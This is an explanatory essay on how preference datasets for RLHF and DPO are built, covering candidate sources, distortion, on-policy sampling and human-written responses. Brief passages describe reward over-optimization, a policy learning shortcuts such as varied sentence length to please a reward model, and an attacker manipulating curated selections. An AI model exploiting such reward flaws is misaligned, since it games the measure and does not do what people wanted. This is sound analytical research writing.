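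Some distortion is unavoidable even with unlimited labels. If people would pick their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time and each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about 2.34. For example, suppose 4.5% of people value a psalm at 1 and everything else at 0, while everyone else values the psalm at 0 and every other response at 0.02. Each comparison then splits about 50:50, because people who value the psalm can choose it at most 100% of the time, however much it means to them. The psalm has an average value of 0.045 and the others 0.019, but the labels don't distinguish it from them.

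The choice of pairs can make the loss much larger. In a version of Gölz and colleagues' example, 95% of people value a response X at 1, A at 0.22 and B at 0, and the other 5% value B at 1 and the other two at 0. A is worth about four times as much as B on average and beats it about 70% of the time. But against X, A wins only 5.1% of the time and B wins 5.9%. So if nearly all the comparisons are against X, the reward model scores B above A. This would be harmless if the policy could write X, but if the starting policy almost never writes X and the KL limit keeps it close to that starting point, training moves it towards B instead.

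Gölz and colleagues prove that this kind of loss from RLHF can grow exponentially as people's choices become less noisy. DPO has the same problem in their analysis. If the two responses in a pair aren't drawn independently, the distortion has no upper limit. They are therefore concerned about Chatbot Arena, which shows new and highly ranked models more often.

These are constructed worst cases, so they are weak evidence about typical losses. The exponential result also holds only when the compared responses are very different from those the starting policy produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the candidates come from that policy.

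They recommend Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that people would choose at least half the time against any other permitted policy. It would favour A over B in this example, because A wins when the two are compared directly. Its guarantee is the best possible, 2.34 at the noise level above, however often each pair appears. But every pair has to appear sometimes, so it wouldn't help with a psalm that nobody compares with anything.

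### What random pairing averages out

A large dataset of randomly chosen pairs reduces some of these effects. Random slips average out, and so does any advantage from appearing on the left if the order is random. A labeler who sees only two responses can't be influenced by a decoy in the same set. In larger sets, decoys could cancel out if clumsy versions of A and B were equally common. But if a model writes mostly responses like A, most of the near copies and clumsy versions will be of A too, and random sampling will reproduce that imbalance in every batch.

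Collecting more labels doesn't remove an effect that is the same throughout the dataset. If labelers always see responses side by side, that format affects their choices however many labelers there are. If people disagree and most comparisons are against one kind of response, a larger sample estimates the resulting scores more precisely, but the scores still depend on that mix of comparisons. Developers can check for this dependence by reweighting the pairs and seeing whether the ranking changes. When labelers choose among more than two responses, developers need to record every candidate shown, because a file that lists only the chosen response and one rejected response omits the others.

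## Sampling from the newest model or from elsewhere

The comparisons in a dataset depend first on where the candidates come from. Many developers prefer on-policy candidates, so that the labels apply to the kind of text the policy writes now. But labelers then see only what the policy already tends to write, and repeated rounds of choosing can narrow that range further.

### Why old labels stop working

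A reward model learns from comparisons between particular responses, and training then moves the policy away from those responses. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI tested how far this shift can go. They trained several policies with KL penalties of different strengths to summarise Reddit posts, then asked labelers to compare the results with summaries by the people who wrote the posts.

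Light optimization made the summaries better. With heavier optimization, labelers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores became anti-correlated with their choices. Researchers call this reward over-optimization. Stiennon and colleagues note that their reward model was trained on a small number of comparisons from a fairly narrow range of summaries. They used an early version of it for this test, and a better one would presumably have stayed accurate under more optimization. But the same thing happened when they optimized ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary, so the problem isn't specific to human labels.

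Bai and colleagues looked for the problem without collecting new labels. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy using only the first reward model. The two models gave the policy similar scores until it had trained on about 150,000 samples, after which the first model's scores were higher. Like other comparisons between reward models, this test would miss a mistake that both models share.

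### Anthropic's repeated collection in 2022

Bai and colleagues thought that their reward models were unreliable at high scores because few of the comparisons involved very good responses. So they trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its responses, and added these comparisons to the old ones. They then trained new reward models and policies on the combined data, and repeated this cycle for about five weeks.

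An experiment with equal amounts of data tested whether this did more than enlarge the dataset. One policy used about 44,000 comparisons between responses from the initial model. The other used about 15,000 of those, 15,000 from the best-of-16 batch and 15,000 that included responses from the newer policies. The settings were otherwise the same, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

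This is good evidence that the source of the candidates matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of on-policy sampling. A third of the second dataset came from picking the best of many samples, which could have helped by itself. Bai and colleagues also suspect that their crowdworkers improved during the project, which could have made the later labels better regardless of where the candidates came from.

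As the candidates improved, the labels became harder to predict. The final reward model correctly predicted 74% of held-out comparisons from the first source, 70% from the second and 67% from the third. Accuracy can fall without a decline in quality, because good responses tend to have similar scores, which makes choices less predictable. Under the Bradley–Terry model, even a perfect reward model would correctly predict the choice between two responses 0.7 points apart only 67% of the time. Bai and colleagues add that good responses were rarer in the training data and may take more skill to tell apart.

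Comparisons between better responses can also show that a measure has stopped working. In Stiennon and colleagues, ROUGE agreed with the labelers about 57% of the time on summaries from a model without preference training. On summaries from the policies trained with human feedback, it agreed about 50% of the time, no better than chance, while the reward models agreed 62% of the time. A developer who relied on comparisons between the older, weaker summaries would have overestimated how well ROUGE judged the newer ones.

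On-policy candidates are much less use for a response that the policy rarely writes, such as C, the one with a psalm.

### What training can do for a rare response

As before, the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty is

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/λ)

Many papers write β for the penalty coefficient λ. Suppose the starting policy writes C with probability 0.001, and C scores 3λ higher than every other response, all of which have the same score. Its new probability is

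0.001 · e³ / (0.999 + 0.001 · e³) ≈ 0.02

With an advantage of 3λ, the policy goes from writing C once in 1,000 responses to once in 50. It would need an advantage of about 6.9λ to write C half the time. A response that starts with zero probability stays at zero, however high its reward. Language models usually give every possible response some probability, but a tiny probability has nearly the same result as zero. An advantage of 3λ raises one in a billion only to one in 50 million.

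A very small λ can make even a rare response likely at the formula's optimum, but real training doesn't get anywhere near that optimum. With the value of 0.001 that Bai and colleagues used, an advantage of 0.021 points would be enough to raise a one-in-a-billion response to an even chance. In training, however, the policy has to write a response before the reward model can score it, and it would almost certainly never write this one. The optimum also depends on the score for C, which may be a guess.

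Training can still make a rare response more likely indirectly. All responses depend on the same network, so rewarding a brief mention of faith could also raise the probability of a psalm. Bai and colleagues wonder whether reinforcement learning gives a model new skills or mostly concentrates it on part of what it already does, but they don't claim to have settled the question. They found that for much of training, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. They suggest that the policy was changing much as it would if one picked the best of many samples from that model.

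*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proves that a DPO training step doesn't change the probability of a response that can't appear among the candidates. This can't hold exactly for a real network, because training on responses A and B can also change the probability of a third response, C.

### How repeated choosing narrows the candidates

Midjourney, an image generator, gives users four versions of an image, and they pick one to enlarge. The enlarged images have ended up in a public dataset that could be used to train later models. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyse what happens if this selection and retraining is repeated for many rounds. They assume that a model draws K candidates independently, that people choose among them according to the many-option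 version of the Bradley–Terry model, and that the next model reproduces the distribution of chosen candidates perfectly.

Each round then multiplies a response's probability by a factor between 0 and K, which is larger for responses with higher rewards. When K is very large, the factor is e^(r(y)) divided by its average over the model's responses. These factors multiply across rounds, so t rounds have the same effect as reinforcement learning with λ = 1/t. After enough rounds, only the responses with the highest reward remain, and selection can't add any that the first model could not write.

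Even a mild preference can nearly eliminate a kind of response. Suppose 10% of a model's replies to grieving people are religious, and labelers who see one religious and one secular reply pick the secular one 60% of the time. If s is the religious share and the next model copies the chosen replies, the new share is

s² + 2s(1 − s) · 0.4

After ten rounds, the share of religious replies has fallen from 10% to 1.2%, although labelers still pick the religious reply in 40% of the pairs that contain one reply of each kind. Such pairs have fallen from 18% of the total to 2.4%, so each new batch of labels provides less evidence about the preference that caused the decline.

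Keeping some outside data in every round prevents this. If half of the training replies always come from the original model, the religious share in the example settles at about 8.5%. In general, a response's probability can't fall below its probability in the outside data multiplied by the share of outside data. Ferbach and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the model can drift from the outside data if chosen samples make up less than 1/K of the training set, where K is the number of responses in each comparison (less than half for pairs, less than a quarter for sets of four).

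They tested this on small images of ten kinds of object, with a classifier in place of people. The classifier favoured images it could classify confidently, whatever they showed. The proportions of the ten kinds still became more and more unequal, presumably because the classifier was more confident about some kinds than others. When two-thirds of the training data were real photographs, the proportions stayed roughly even and the average reward still rose. A preference for one quality can therefore reduce variety even when nobody objects to that variety.

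In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that people's preferences stay the same and suppose instead that people gradually come to like whatever the model usually shows them. Without outside data, any kind of output with a large enough early lead takes over. In their simulation, an initial preference for aeroplanes raised the share of aeroplane images from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, while an initial preference for cats led to mostly cat images. When real photographs made up 90% of the training data, the proportions stayed close to even in both cases.

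That is a lot of outside data, but smaller amounts can help if developers choose them well. With 50% ordinary photographs, the four kinds of object the researchers wanted to protect ended up at 6% to 8% each. All four stayed above 8% with only 33% photographs, weighted towards those objects. The total cost was slightly higher because the researchers assumed that photographs of these objects were expensive to collect. By analogy, a developer who wanted to preserve religious replies might do better to add a few hundred good ones than thousands of typical conversations.

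Wei and colleagues prove that the outcome doesn't depend on the starting point if there is enough outside data, but their proof requires much more of it than the simulations did. For choices as sharp as those in their image experiments, their formula would allow fewer than one chosen sample in ten billion to come from the model. They acknowledge that the formula uses worst-case constants. The drift in preferences comes from an equation rather than from observing people. If it does happen, it would be hard to detect from preference labels, because people who had come to like secular replies would give the same labels as people who had always liked them.

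Outside data is also a weak defence against bad choices. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) describes image experiments in which adding a limited amount of real data failed to protect the model from an attacker who manipulated the selections.

These models of repeated choosing overestimate the danger for some training methods. Bai and colleagues trained a new policy in each round instead of continuing to train the last one, and they kept the old comparisons, so the effects of successive rounds didn't simply multiply. Multiplication better describes methods that measure the KL penalty from the previous round's policy, because that reference point moves every round.

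### When new labels reinforce old mistakes

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that repeated rounds of label collection and training can make a reward model's mistakes worse. These rounds are supposed to correct the mistakes. If the reward model overrates a kind of response, the policy will write more responses of that kind, labelers will reject them, and the next reward model will score them lower.

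Standard training treats the reward model as fixed, so it optimizes the policy for whatever the current version overrates, without accounting for how the policy's responses will affect the next version. The next reward model then learns mainly from those low-quality responses. A flexible enough reward model should learn that they are bad. In the researchers' small-scale tests, the failure was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people valued, so fitting the new data couldn't remove all of its errors.

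Gauthier and colleagues propose a penalty on the policy's influence over the next reward model. They report that a Llama model with about a billion parameters produced better-aligned responses when trained with this penalty than with standard training. Their theory assumes that the reward model has a single best fit to any dataset, which isn't generally true of large neural networks. Their work is a plausible warning about relying entirely on the latest policy, but it doesn't show how often the failure happens in practice.

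### Sampling between the current and starting policies

Even if the aim is only to improve the current policy, drawing both candidates from it may not be the best use of labels. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, point out that fitting the labels and increasing the true reward can pull the policy in different directions. Part of the reason is that the Bradley–Terry curve flattens at large gaps. Suppose the true gap between two responses is 2 points but the policy's implied gap is zero. The predicted chance of choosing the better one is 50% when it should be 88%, so the labels lead to a large correction. If the true gap is 6 and the implied gap is 4, the error is also 2 points, but the predicted chance is 98.2% when it should be 99.8%, so the correction is tiny.

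Their method changes which pairs labelers see. As in DPO, the policy π implies a score r = λ · ln(π/π₀) for every response. From this they define two variations on the policy:

π⁺ ∝ π · e^r, which equals π · (π/π₀)^λ

π⁻ ∝ π · e^(−r), which equals π^(1−λ) · π₀^λ

The first variation of the policy goes further in the direction that training has already taken, and the second lies between the current policy and the starting one. In the theoretical version, labelers compare one response from each variation at least half the time, and two samples from the current policy the rest of the time. Feng and colleagues prove that, with suitable weights on the prompts, training on these labels moves the policy approximately in the direction that most increases the true reward minus the KL penalty.

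In experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the method reached similar performance with over 40% less labelling and computation when new labels were collected after each pass through the data. However, a reward model supplied all the labels. The savings could be smaller with human labellers, whose preferences may not fit the Bradley–Terry model as well.

The method would barely help the grieving woman. Suppose training has reduced C's probability from 0.02 to 0.001. With λ at 0.1, sampling from π⁻ would raise it only to about 0.00135. Both variations stay close to what the current policy writes, which is sensible for improving that policy efficiently but not for finding responses it leaves out.

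### Better responses from other models

Off-policy candidates can introduce responses that the current policy seldom writes. Pan and colleagues studied which properties of such data matter for DPO. They collected five responses to each prompt, mostly from existing datasets and other models, and ranked them with a reward model. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on different pairings and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses an AI judge to compare answers and corrects for their length.

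The quality of the chosen response made the most difference. The model scored 12.7 before training. After training on one large set of prompts, it scored 25.8 when the chosen response was the second worst of the five and the rejected one was the worst. When the chosen response was the best of the five, it scored between 33.6 and 36.5, whichever of the others was rejected.

A separate test compared the effect of the chosen response's quality with the effect of the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses. Better chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap stayed about the same. Keeping the chosen responses and widening the gap with worse rejected ones added only 0.8 to 1.4 points, which is a good reason not to fill a dataset with obviously bad alternatives.

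Pan and colleagues explain this with a formula for the policy that DPO would reach if the chosen and rejected responses were independent draws from two distributions, π_w and π_l:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · (π_w(y)/π_l(y))^(1/λ)

If the rejected responses come from the starting policy and λ is 1, this simplifies to π_w, so the policy learns to imitate the chosen responses. Suppose the starting policy writes C 0.1% of the time, but another model supplied many of the candidates and C makes up 30% of the chosen ones. DPO's target policy would then write C 30% of the time, compared with 2% in the earlier example.

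This shows how much off-policy candidates can achieve and how they can mislead. The 30% depends both on how much people liked C and on how often the developer included it among the candidates. If every chosen response came from one model and every rejected response from another, the policy would learn to copy the first model's habits, whether or not anyone preferred them.

Mixing the two sources worked well in one of the tests. Replacing 10% of the data with pairs in which the current policy wrote the rejected response raised the AlpacaEval score from 34.5 to 39.4. When the chosen responses were poor, the same change only raised it from 25.8 to 27.7. Using 20% gave no further improvement, and scores on a truthfulness test fell slightly when the chosen responses were good. So on-policy data seems to supplement good outside responses but not replace them. A reward model defined "good" and an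 AI judge measured most of the improvement, so the results can't show whether people would have chosen the same responses.

### Asking about hypothetical behaviour

Both approaches so far use responses that a model happens to produce. A developer could instead construct candidates to learn what the existing labels don't reveal about people's preferences. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for doing this with simulated vehicles and other simple tasks.

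They use runaway trains to illustrate the problem. Suppose we have only seen someone judge cases in which one track is empty, or in which staying on course would harm fewer people than switching. Someone who wants to minimise the number of deaths and someone who refuses to cause harm by intervening would agree about all of these. To tell them apart, we would have to ask about a train that is heading for several people but could switch to a track with one person on it. Such cases are rare, so we would wait a long time for one to come up.

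The method first trains a model of how the environment works, using data from random exploration. It then searches for imaginary sequences of events that are useful to ask about, of four kinds:

- ones on which several reward models disagree, because a label is likely to change their predictions
- ones with a high predicted reward, to catch behaviour that the reward models overrate
- ones with a low predicted reward, to learn about danger without causing any
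- ones unlike anything in the existing data

The user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, the reward models learn from the labels, and the search starts again. All of this happens before the agent acts in the real environment.

In a navigation task, the method identified every unsafe state, and the agent never entered one. Agents trained with the older methods failed 75% of the time. In new environments, the method's final performance was at least twice as good as theirs. The differences are impressive, but simulated users gave all the labels, and an unsafe position on a map is much easier to define than a bad reply to someone who is grieving.

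In the grief example, the three possible rewards agree about A and B but disagree widely about C. A search for disagreement would therefore pick C or something like it, even if the policy almost never wrote it. A developer could ask a language model for many unusual replies and show labelers the ones on which different reward models disagree most.

The search has to balance how informative its examples are against how realistic they are. Without any restriction, it can produce events that users can't make sense of, and the equivalent for text might be a string of nonsense to which reward models happen to give different scores. Reddy and colleagues limit this by favouring sequences to which their model of the environment assigns high probability. For text, the current policy would be the wrong test of realism, because it also assigns low probability to a psalm. A model that has only been pretrained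 on human text would probably be a better test.

### Easy comparisons and fine distinctions

Unusual candidates often lead to easy comparisons, and a label that everyone could have predicted is worth little. For two responses that differ in only one feature, we can calculate how much a label tells us about that feature's weight. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information per label is d² · p · (1 − p), where d is the difference in the feature and p is the chance of choosing the better response. If the true weight is 1, d is also the gap in score:

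| Gap in score | Chance of choosing the better response | Information per label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.17 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.005 |

A pair is most informative when the gap between its two responses is about 2.4 points. With smaller gaps, the labeler's choice is too random, and with very large gaps, the labeler makes the same choice whether the weight is 0.8 or 1.2. For example, the woman would choose a psalm over a page of random symbols, but so would most people who would rather not have a psalm.

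When two replies are very different, the label also doesn't show which details she prefers. If she prefers C to A, we learn that she wants religious comfort, but not whether she would rather have a familiar psalm or a short prayer, or how the reply should introduce it. To learn that, we need to compare two religious replies. If the policy writes religious replies 2% of the time, only 0.04% of on-policy pairs will contain two of them, compared with 9% if it writes them 30% of the time. It would therefore make sense to use off-policy candidates first, to find out whether people want this kind of reply, and to collect on-policy labels once the policy writes it often enough for labelers to compare good versions with better ones.

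## Human-written responses among the candidates

People are the most obvious source of responses that a policy rarely produces. A hospital chaplain answering the grieving woman's message might well offer a psalm, even if no available model would. Including the chaplain's reply among the candidates lets labelers choose it. Whether this improves the policy depends on how labelers judge human writing, how a reward model scores it, and what the policy learns from training on the resulting pairs.

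### Early comparisons

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues mixed Reddit users' own summaries (the reference summaries) into the comparisons alongside model samples. Labelers came to prefer the models' summaries, choosing the larger model's over the references about 65% of the time even after the researchers controlled for length. The references weren't very hard to beat, since Reddit users had written them for other readers and had never seen the labelers' criteria.

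Two years later, Bai and colleagues compared Anthropic's assistants with writers they had hired. Crowdworkers preferred the assistants 56% of the time in one comparison and 51% in another. Bai and colleagues cautioned that the prompts were fairly easy. A good writer can't do much better than a competent model on an easy prompt, so we can't infer much about harder prompts from a result near 50%.

These models are long obsolete, but the results are still a reason not to assume that labelers will pick the human response.

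### Skilled writers and newer models

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to write fiction in the style of 50 acclaimed authors. For each author, three writers each wrote an excerpt of up to 450 words, using 20 samples of the author's prose, a description of the style and detailed instructions about the content. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. For each of 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on the author's complete works.

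The 28 writers judged the resulting pairs, though never their own excerpts, and so did 516 college-educated general readers. The researchers hid who had written what and randomised which excerpt appeared on the left. Here is how often each group chose the model's excerpt as the better written one:

| Judges | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | 57% | 70% |

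The percentages for prompted models are converted from the reported odds ratios. The trained writers' ratio of 0.13 means they chose the human excerpt 73% of the time, a preference of less than three to one. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe it as roughly an eightfold preference, but their ratio divides the odds of choosing the model's excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one, which squares the ordinary odds. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) report 82.7% for the same experiment because they settled each pair by a majority vote of three experts.

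Whether human writing wins therefore depends on who is judging. In their written explanations, general readers mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, while the trained writers discussed narrative voice, imagery and characters' inner lives. The general readers also hardly agreed with one another about the quality of the prompted excerpts. Their agreement was 0.08, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.41 for the trained writers. Most preference datasets rely on labelers who are probably more like the general readers. If a developer added skilled human fiction to the candidates and asked crowdworkers to compare them, the labels could slightly disfavor the human fiction.

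The experiment didn't test what the writers would have written in their own voices, because everyone was imitating someone else. The expert judges came from the same programmes as the people they were judging and may share their tastes. The models date from 2024, and newer ones might do better with prompting alone.

Like the general readers, people who took a New York Times quiz tended to prefer AI writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that more than 86,000 people took it without knowing who had written each passage, and 54% preferred the AI's. However, *AI or Humans?* (2026), a blog post about the quiz, points out that an AI system chose the human passages before writing its own versions. It may have chosen passages it could match. FlowingData (2026) adds that the passages were short and isolated, so they didn't need the coherence that a longer piece requires.

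Readers also respond to who they think wrote a text. A study by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, covered in the news in August 2026, compared three stories from established literary journals with three similar ones from ChatGPT, according to The Indian Express' *AI-written stories fool readers just fine*. Digital Trends' *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* reports that each participant in the first experiment rated one story, with an authorship label that was sometimes false. Participants gave higher ratings to ChatGPT's stories, and also to stories labelled as human, whoever had written them. In a later test, they did about as well as chance at guessing which of two stories was human. With only three stories on each side, the result may reflect those particular stories more than human and AI fiction in general. The label's effect is more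 relevant here, because it means that a developer who tells labelers which candidate is human will probably change their choices.

### How reward models score human text

A reward model trained only on comparisons between model responses has to extrapolate when it scores the chaplain's reply. In *ReMoDetect*, Lee, Tack and Shin (2024) found that human text can get lower scores as a result. They used an existing 500-million-parameter reward model to score stories by GPT-4 and by people. In a randomly chosen pair with one story of each kind, GPT-4's story scored higher 92.8% of the time. The average across fiction, news and biomedical writing was 79%.

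Lee and colleagues explain that training pushes models to maximise predicted preference, so their text scores higher than anything people write. This is plausible, but no labeler compared these particular texts. The reward model may have correctly predicted that people would prefer GPT-4's stories, or it may just have learned to give higher scores to the style of the responses it was trained on.

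Later work found that reward models differ a lot in how often they favour model-written text. In *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the same reward model on a larger benchmark, where it scored the model-written text higher only 70% to 73% of the time in the main tasks. One newer reward model did so about 51% of the time, and another did so 45% to 49% of the time, slightly favouring the human text. The model-written texts came from older systems such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so these figures may not hold for current systems.

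Liu and colleagues separated the two kinds of text much better with the log ratio that DPO uses in place of a reward, calculated from an instruction-tuned model and its pretrained base model. Model-written text scored higher 97% to 98% of the time with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and 85% to 88% of the time with a Gemma model. The ratio is high when tuning has made a text more likely, so text that sounds like a tuned assistant tends to score higher. It would be a poor way to judge whether the chaplain's reply was good.

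*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that compares reward models' choices with human judgments of stories. It contains 1,133 premises, each with four stories, one of which is labeled the best. In 509 cases, a person wrote the best story and models wrote the other three. In the other 624, models wrote all four. Existing reward models did significantly worse when a person had written the best story. One evaluation method based on a language model picked the best story 94% of the time when models wrote all four, but only 54% of the time when a person wrote the best one. Random picking would give 25%.

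Several reward models had an overall accuracy below 25%, which suggests that they were systematically choosing something other than the correct response. The worst in the benchmark got 14.9% of the cases right, close to the 14% or so expected of a reward model that never picked a human story and otherwise chose at random.

The benchmark probably exaggerates the problem, though. Xia and colleagues assumed that the human story was the best of the four and asked annotators only to confirm it. Annotators confirmed it in 509 of 600 cases and were unsure about the other 91, which the researchers dropped. That leaves no case in which an annotator preferred a model's story. This is hard to believe, given that general readers in the blind experiment preferred prompted models' excerpts 57% of the time. The human stories were also amateur fiction from Reddit, not the work of trained writers. For most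 of the other cases, four language models voted on the right answer and people then checked it. A language model's 94% accuracy on those cases may partly reflect agreement with other language models.

### When the human response always wins

Suppose a developer finds that the reward model underrates human text and adds thousands of pairs in which a human response beats a model's. The reward model could learn to favour the content of the human responses or signs that a person wrote them, and these pairs alone can't show which it has learned.

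Let s be religious comfort, as before, and let h be 1 if a reply reads as if a person wrote it and 0 otherwise. The chaplain's reply has s = 1 and h = 1. Response A has s = 0 and h = 0. Assume that the replies are equally clear and that labelers choose the chaplain's 95% of the time, which implies a gap of 3 points. At least three rewards fit:

| Reward | Chaplain's reply over A | Model-written psalm over A | Secular human reply over A |
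|---|---|---|---|
| 3s | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| 3h | 95% | 50% | 95% |
| 1.5s + 1.5h | 95% | 82% | 82% |

The second reward would be useless to the grieving woman. It would not encourage a policy to offer a psalm, but the policy might learn to leave in a typo or vary the length of its sentences if the reward model relies on those signs.

Reward models can learn such signs easily. After their first test, Lee and colleagues deliberately trained the reward model to recognise authorship. They used the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions, always marking ChatGPT's answer as the winner. They also included human answers that a Llama model had half rewritten, and ranked these in the middle. No labeler had expressed a preference in any of these pairs. The trained model scored stories by Claude 3 Opus, which it had never seen, above human ones 99.5% of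 the time. Reversing the labels would presumably teach a reward model to favour human text in the same way, though it might take more data because this one already favoured model text before the training.

Larger language models can recognise authorship without special training. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that current frontier models identify AI text as well as specialised detectors and can also name the company whose model wrote it. A reward model built on such a language model would start out with much of this ability.

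Xia and colleagues seem to have run into this problem. They first trained a reward model with human stories as the chosen responses and model-written ones as the rejected responses, and it scored below 30% on their benchmark. They suspect that it relied on superficial differences in language instead of quality, which may be right. But recognising human authorship would have helped on this benchmark. A reward model that only recognised human authorship would get all 509 cases with a human winner right and about a quarter of the rest, for a total of 59%. So theirs must have learned something narrower, perhaps some quirk of the stories or models in the training data.

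Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Chen, Deng and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses this kind of pairing on purpose. It starts with a dataset of example answers and has the current model answer the same prompts. In every pair, it treats the example as chosen and the model's answer as rejected, without anyone comparing the two. The model trains on these pairs with a loss much like DPO's, writes new answers, and trains again.

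The formula from Pan and colleagues implies that, with λ at 1, the policy would learn to imitate the examples whether or not people preferred them. This is a reasonable way to get more out of a set of good examples, but the pairs contain no information about preferences beyond the decision to use those examples. SPIN doesn't need human text, and its main experiments used conversations that ChatGPT had written as the examples.

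Signs of authorship can also reflect the quality of the writing. In the fiction experiment, trained writers were less likely to choose a prompted excerpt if an AI detector was more confident that a model had written it. The density of clichés accounted for about 16% of this relationship. Clichés suggest that a model wrote the text, but they are also bad writing, so a reward model that learned to penalise them would have learned something the writers cared about. Fine-tuning the models reduced the share of excerpts the detector flagged from 97% to 3%, and clichés no longer explained a significant part of the writers' choices.

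### Adding human stories more carefully

Xia and colleagues then built a dataset of about 100,000 pairs that avoided the plain contrast between human and model stories. It drew on human writing in three ways:

- About 6,000 pairs contain two human stories from the same category or author's column on Douban, a Chinese website, and the one with more readers is the chosen story.
- About 30,000 pairs contain a human story and a model's rewrite of part of it, such as the ending, and the original is always the chosen story.
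- About 10,000 pairs contain two model-written stories, and the chosen one comes from a model that had access to a human version.

In the remaining pairs, models wrote both stories without this help. Training on the full dataset raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 53.5% to 75%. GPT-4o, the best existing judge, reached 66.3%. The researchers then replaced the human-based parts, one at a time, with the same number of purely model-written pairs. Accuracy fell by 1.1 points without the pairs of human stories, 5.1 without the rewrites and 2.2 without the guided stories. They didn't remove all three at once, so the total contribution of human writing is unclear.

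The rewrites helped most, perhaps partly because they were the most numerous. They are also the only pairs that directly train the reward model to prefer human text, which is the right answer in 45% of the benchmark. The researchers checked only 20 of the rewrites to confirm that the originals were better. They meant the rewrites to be worse, but they sometimes asked the model to make a passage more vivid or poetic, so a few "rejected" stories may have been improvements.

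In a separate, more reassuring test, a single Llama model wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, and people ranked them. The new reward models picked a lower-ranked story than their competitors did in fewer than 30% of cases. Recognising human authorship couldn't have helped directly, because all the stories came from the same model, so the reward models had evidently learned something about what makes a story good.

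The reward models had probably also learned a shortcut. Sentence length varied more in the stories that the Qwen-based reward model chose than in the benchmark's winners, by about 12% on one measure. Uneven sentence lengths are typical of human prose, and Xia and colleagues suspect that the reward model treats them as a sign of quality. A policy trained on this reward model could learn to vary its sentence lengths without writing better stories.

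### Separating content from authorship

Matching the length and content of the candidates removes the simplest confounds. In the fiction experiment, the writers and the models followed the same description of what should happen in each excerpt, and the writers had to keep to the length of the original, which makes it a fair test of how well they write. But if the chaplain and the model had to follow the same secular outline, the chaplain couldn't offer a psalm, which is the kind of response the chaplain was included to add.

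A better design varies content and authorship separately. The developer could ask the chaplain for one reply with a psalm and one without, and ask a model for the same two. Labelers would compare the two human replies with each other and the two model replies with each other. Authorship can't explain the choice within either pair, so the labels identify the weight on religious comfort. Comparing the model's psalm reply with A would quickly distinguish the first two rewards in the table above, since one predicts 95% and the other 50%. Comparing a human and a model reply with the same content would show how much authorship matters.

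Keeping authorship the same on both sides of a pair is easier and more effective than trying to disguise it by having a model rewrite everything in the same style. *StoryScope* (2026) examined 10,272 prompts, each with one human story and five by different models. A classifier that used only narrative features, not style, could still separate human from model stories. It scored 93.2% on a measure that weights the two groups equally, and 93.9% after the stories were edited for style.

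Comparisons between human responses also need to be fair. A story's readership on Douban depends on its author's reputation and its title as well as its quality. The two stories in each pair were also written without a shared prompt, and GPT-4o invented a premise afterwards that could have led to both. A better comparison would have several people answer the same prompt and labelers choose among the answers without knowing who wrote them.

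Having several writers per prompt also helps a developer distinguish the effect of one person's talent and habits from that of human writing in general. With only the chaplain's reply, a developer can't tell whether labelers like human replies, religious replies or this chaplain's in particular. The fiction experiment used three writers per author for a similar reason. More writers also make an unusual response more likely to appear. If one writer in ten would offer the grieving woman a psalm, the chance of getting at least one psalm is 10% with one writer, 27% with three and 65% with ten.

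At the $75 per excerpt the researchers paid, however, three human responses to each of 1,000 prompts would cost $225,000, not counting the cost of comparing them. A reply to a grieving person might be cheaper than a literary excerpt, but it still makes sense to use human writers only for prompts where models keep giving the same kind of answer.

After training, developers can test whether a reward model has learned to recognise authorship. It probably has if it does well on pairs of a human and a model response but scores close to chance when both responses come from humans or both come from models.

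### What the chaplain doesn't know

A human writer can introduce content that no model in the pool offers. Once labelers have compared it with other responses, its score can be based on those comparisons instead of guessed. One good example may be enough to start with, because the developer can show it to a model, ask for more replies of the same kind, and use those for most of the later comparisons.

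But the writer is guessing what the woman wants, just as the model is. Her message doesn't mention religion, and a writer hired for general work might well send her something like A. The chaplain thinks of a psalm because chaplains often do. If she belongs to a different tradition, or wants help with her own prayer rather than someone else's words, the chaplain's reply may fall short in a way her label doesn't reveal.

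Developers could recruit writers who share the labelers' faith or have been through a similar loss, which would probably improve the guesses. They could also let the woman edit the reply or write her own, since she knows what was missing.

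## Letting people edit, explain or write what they want

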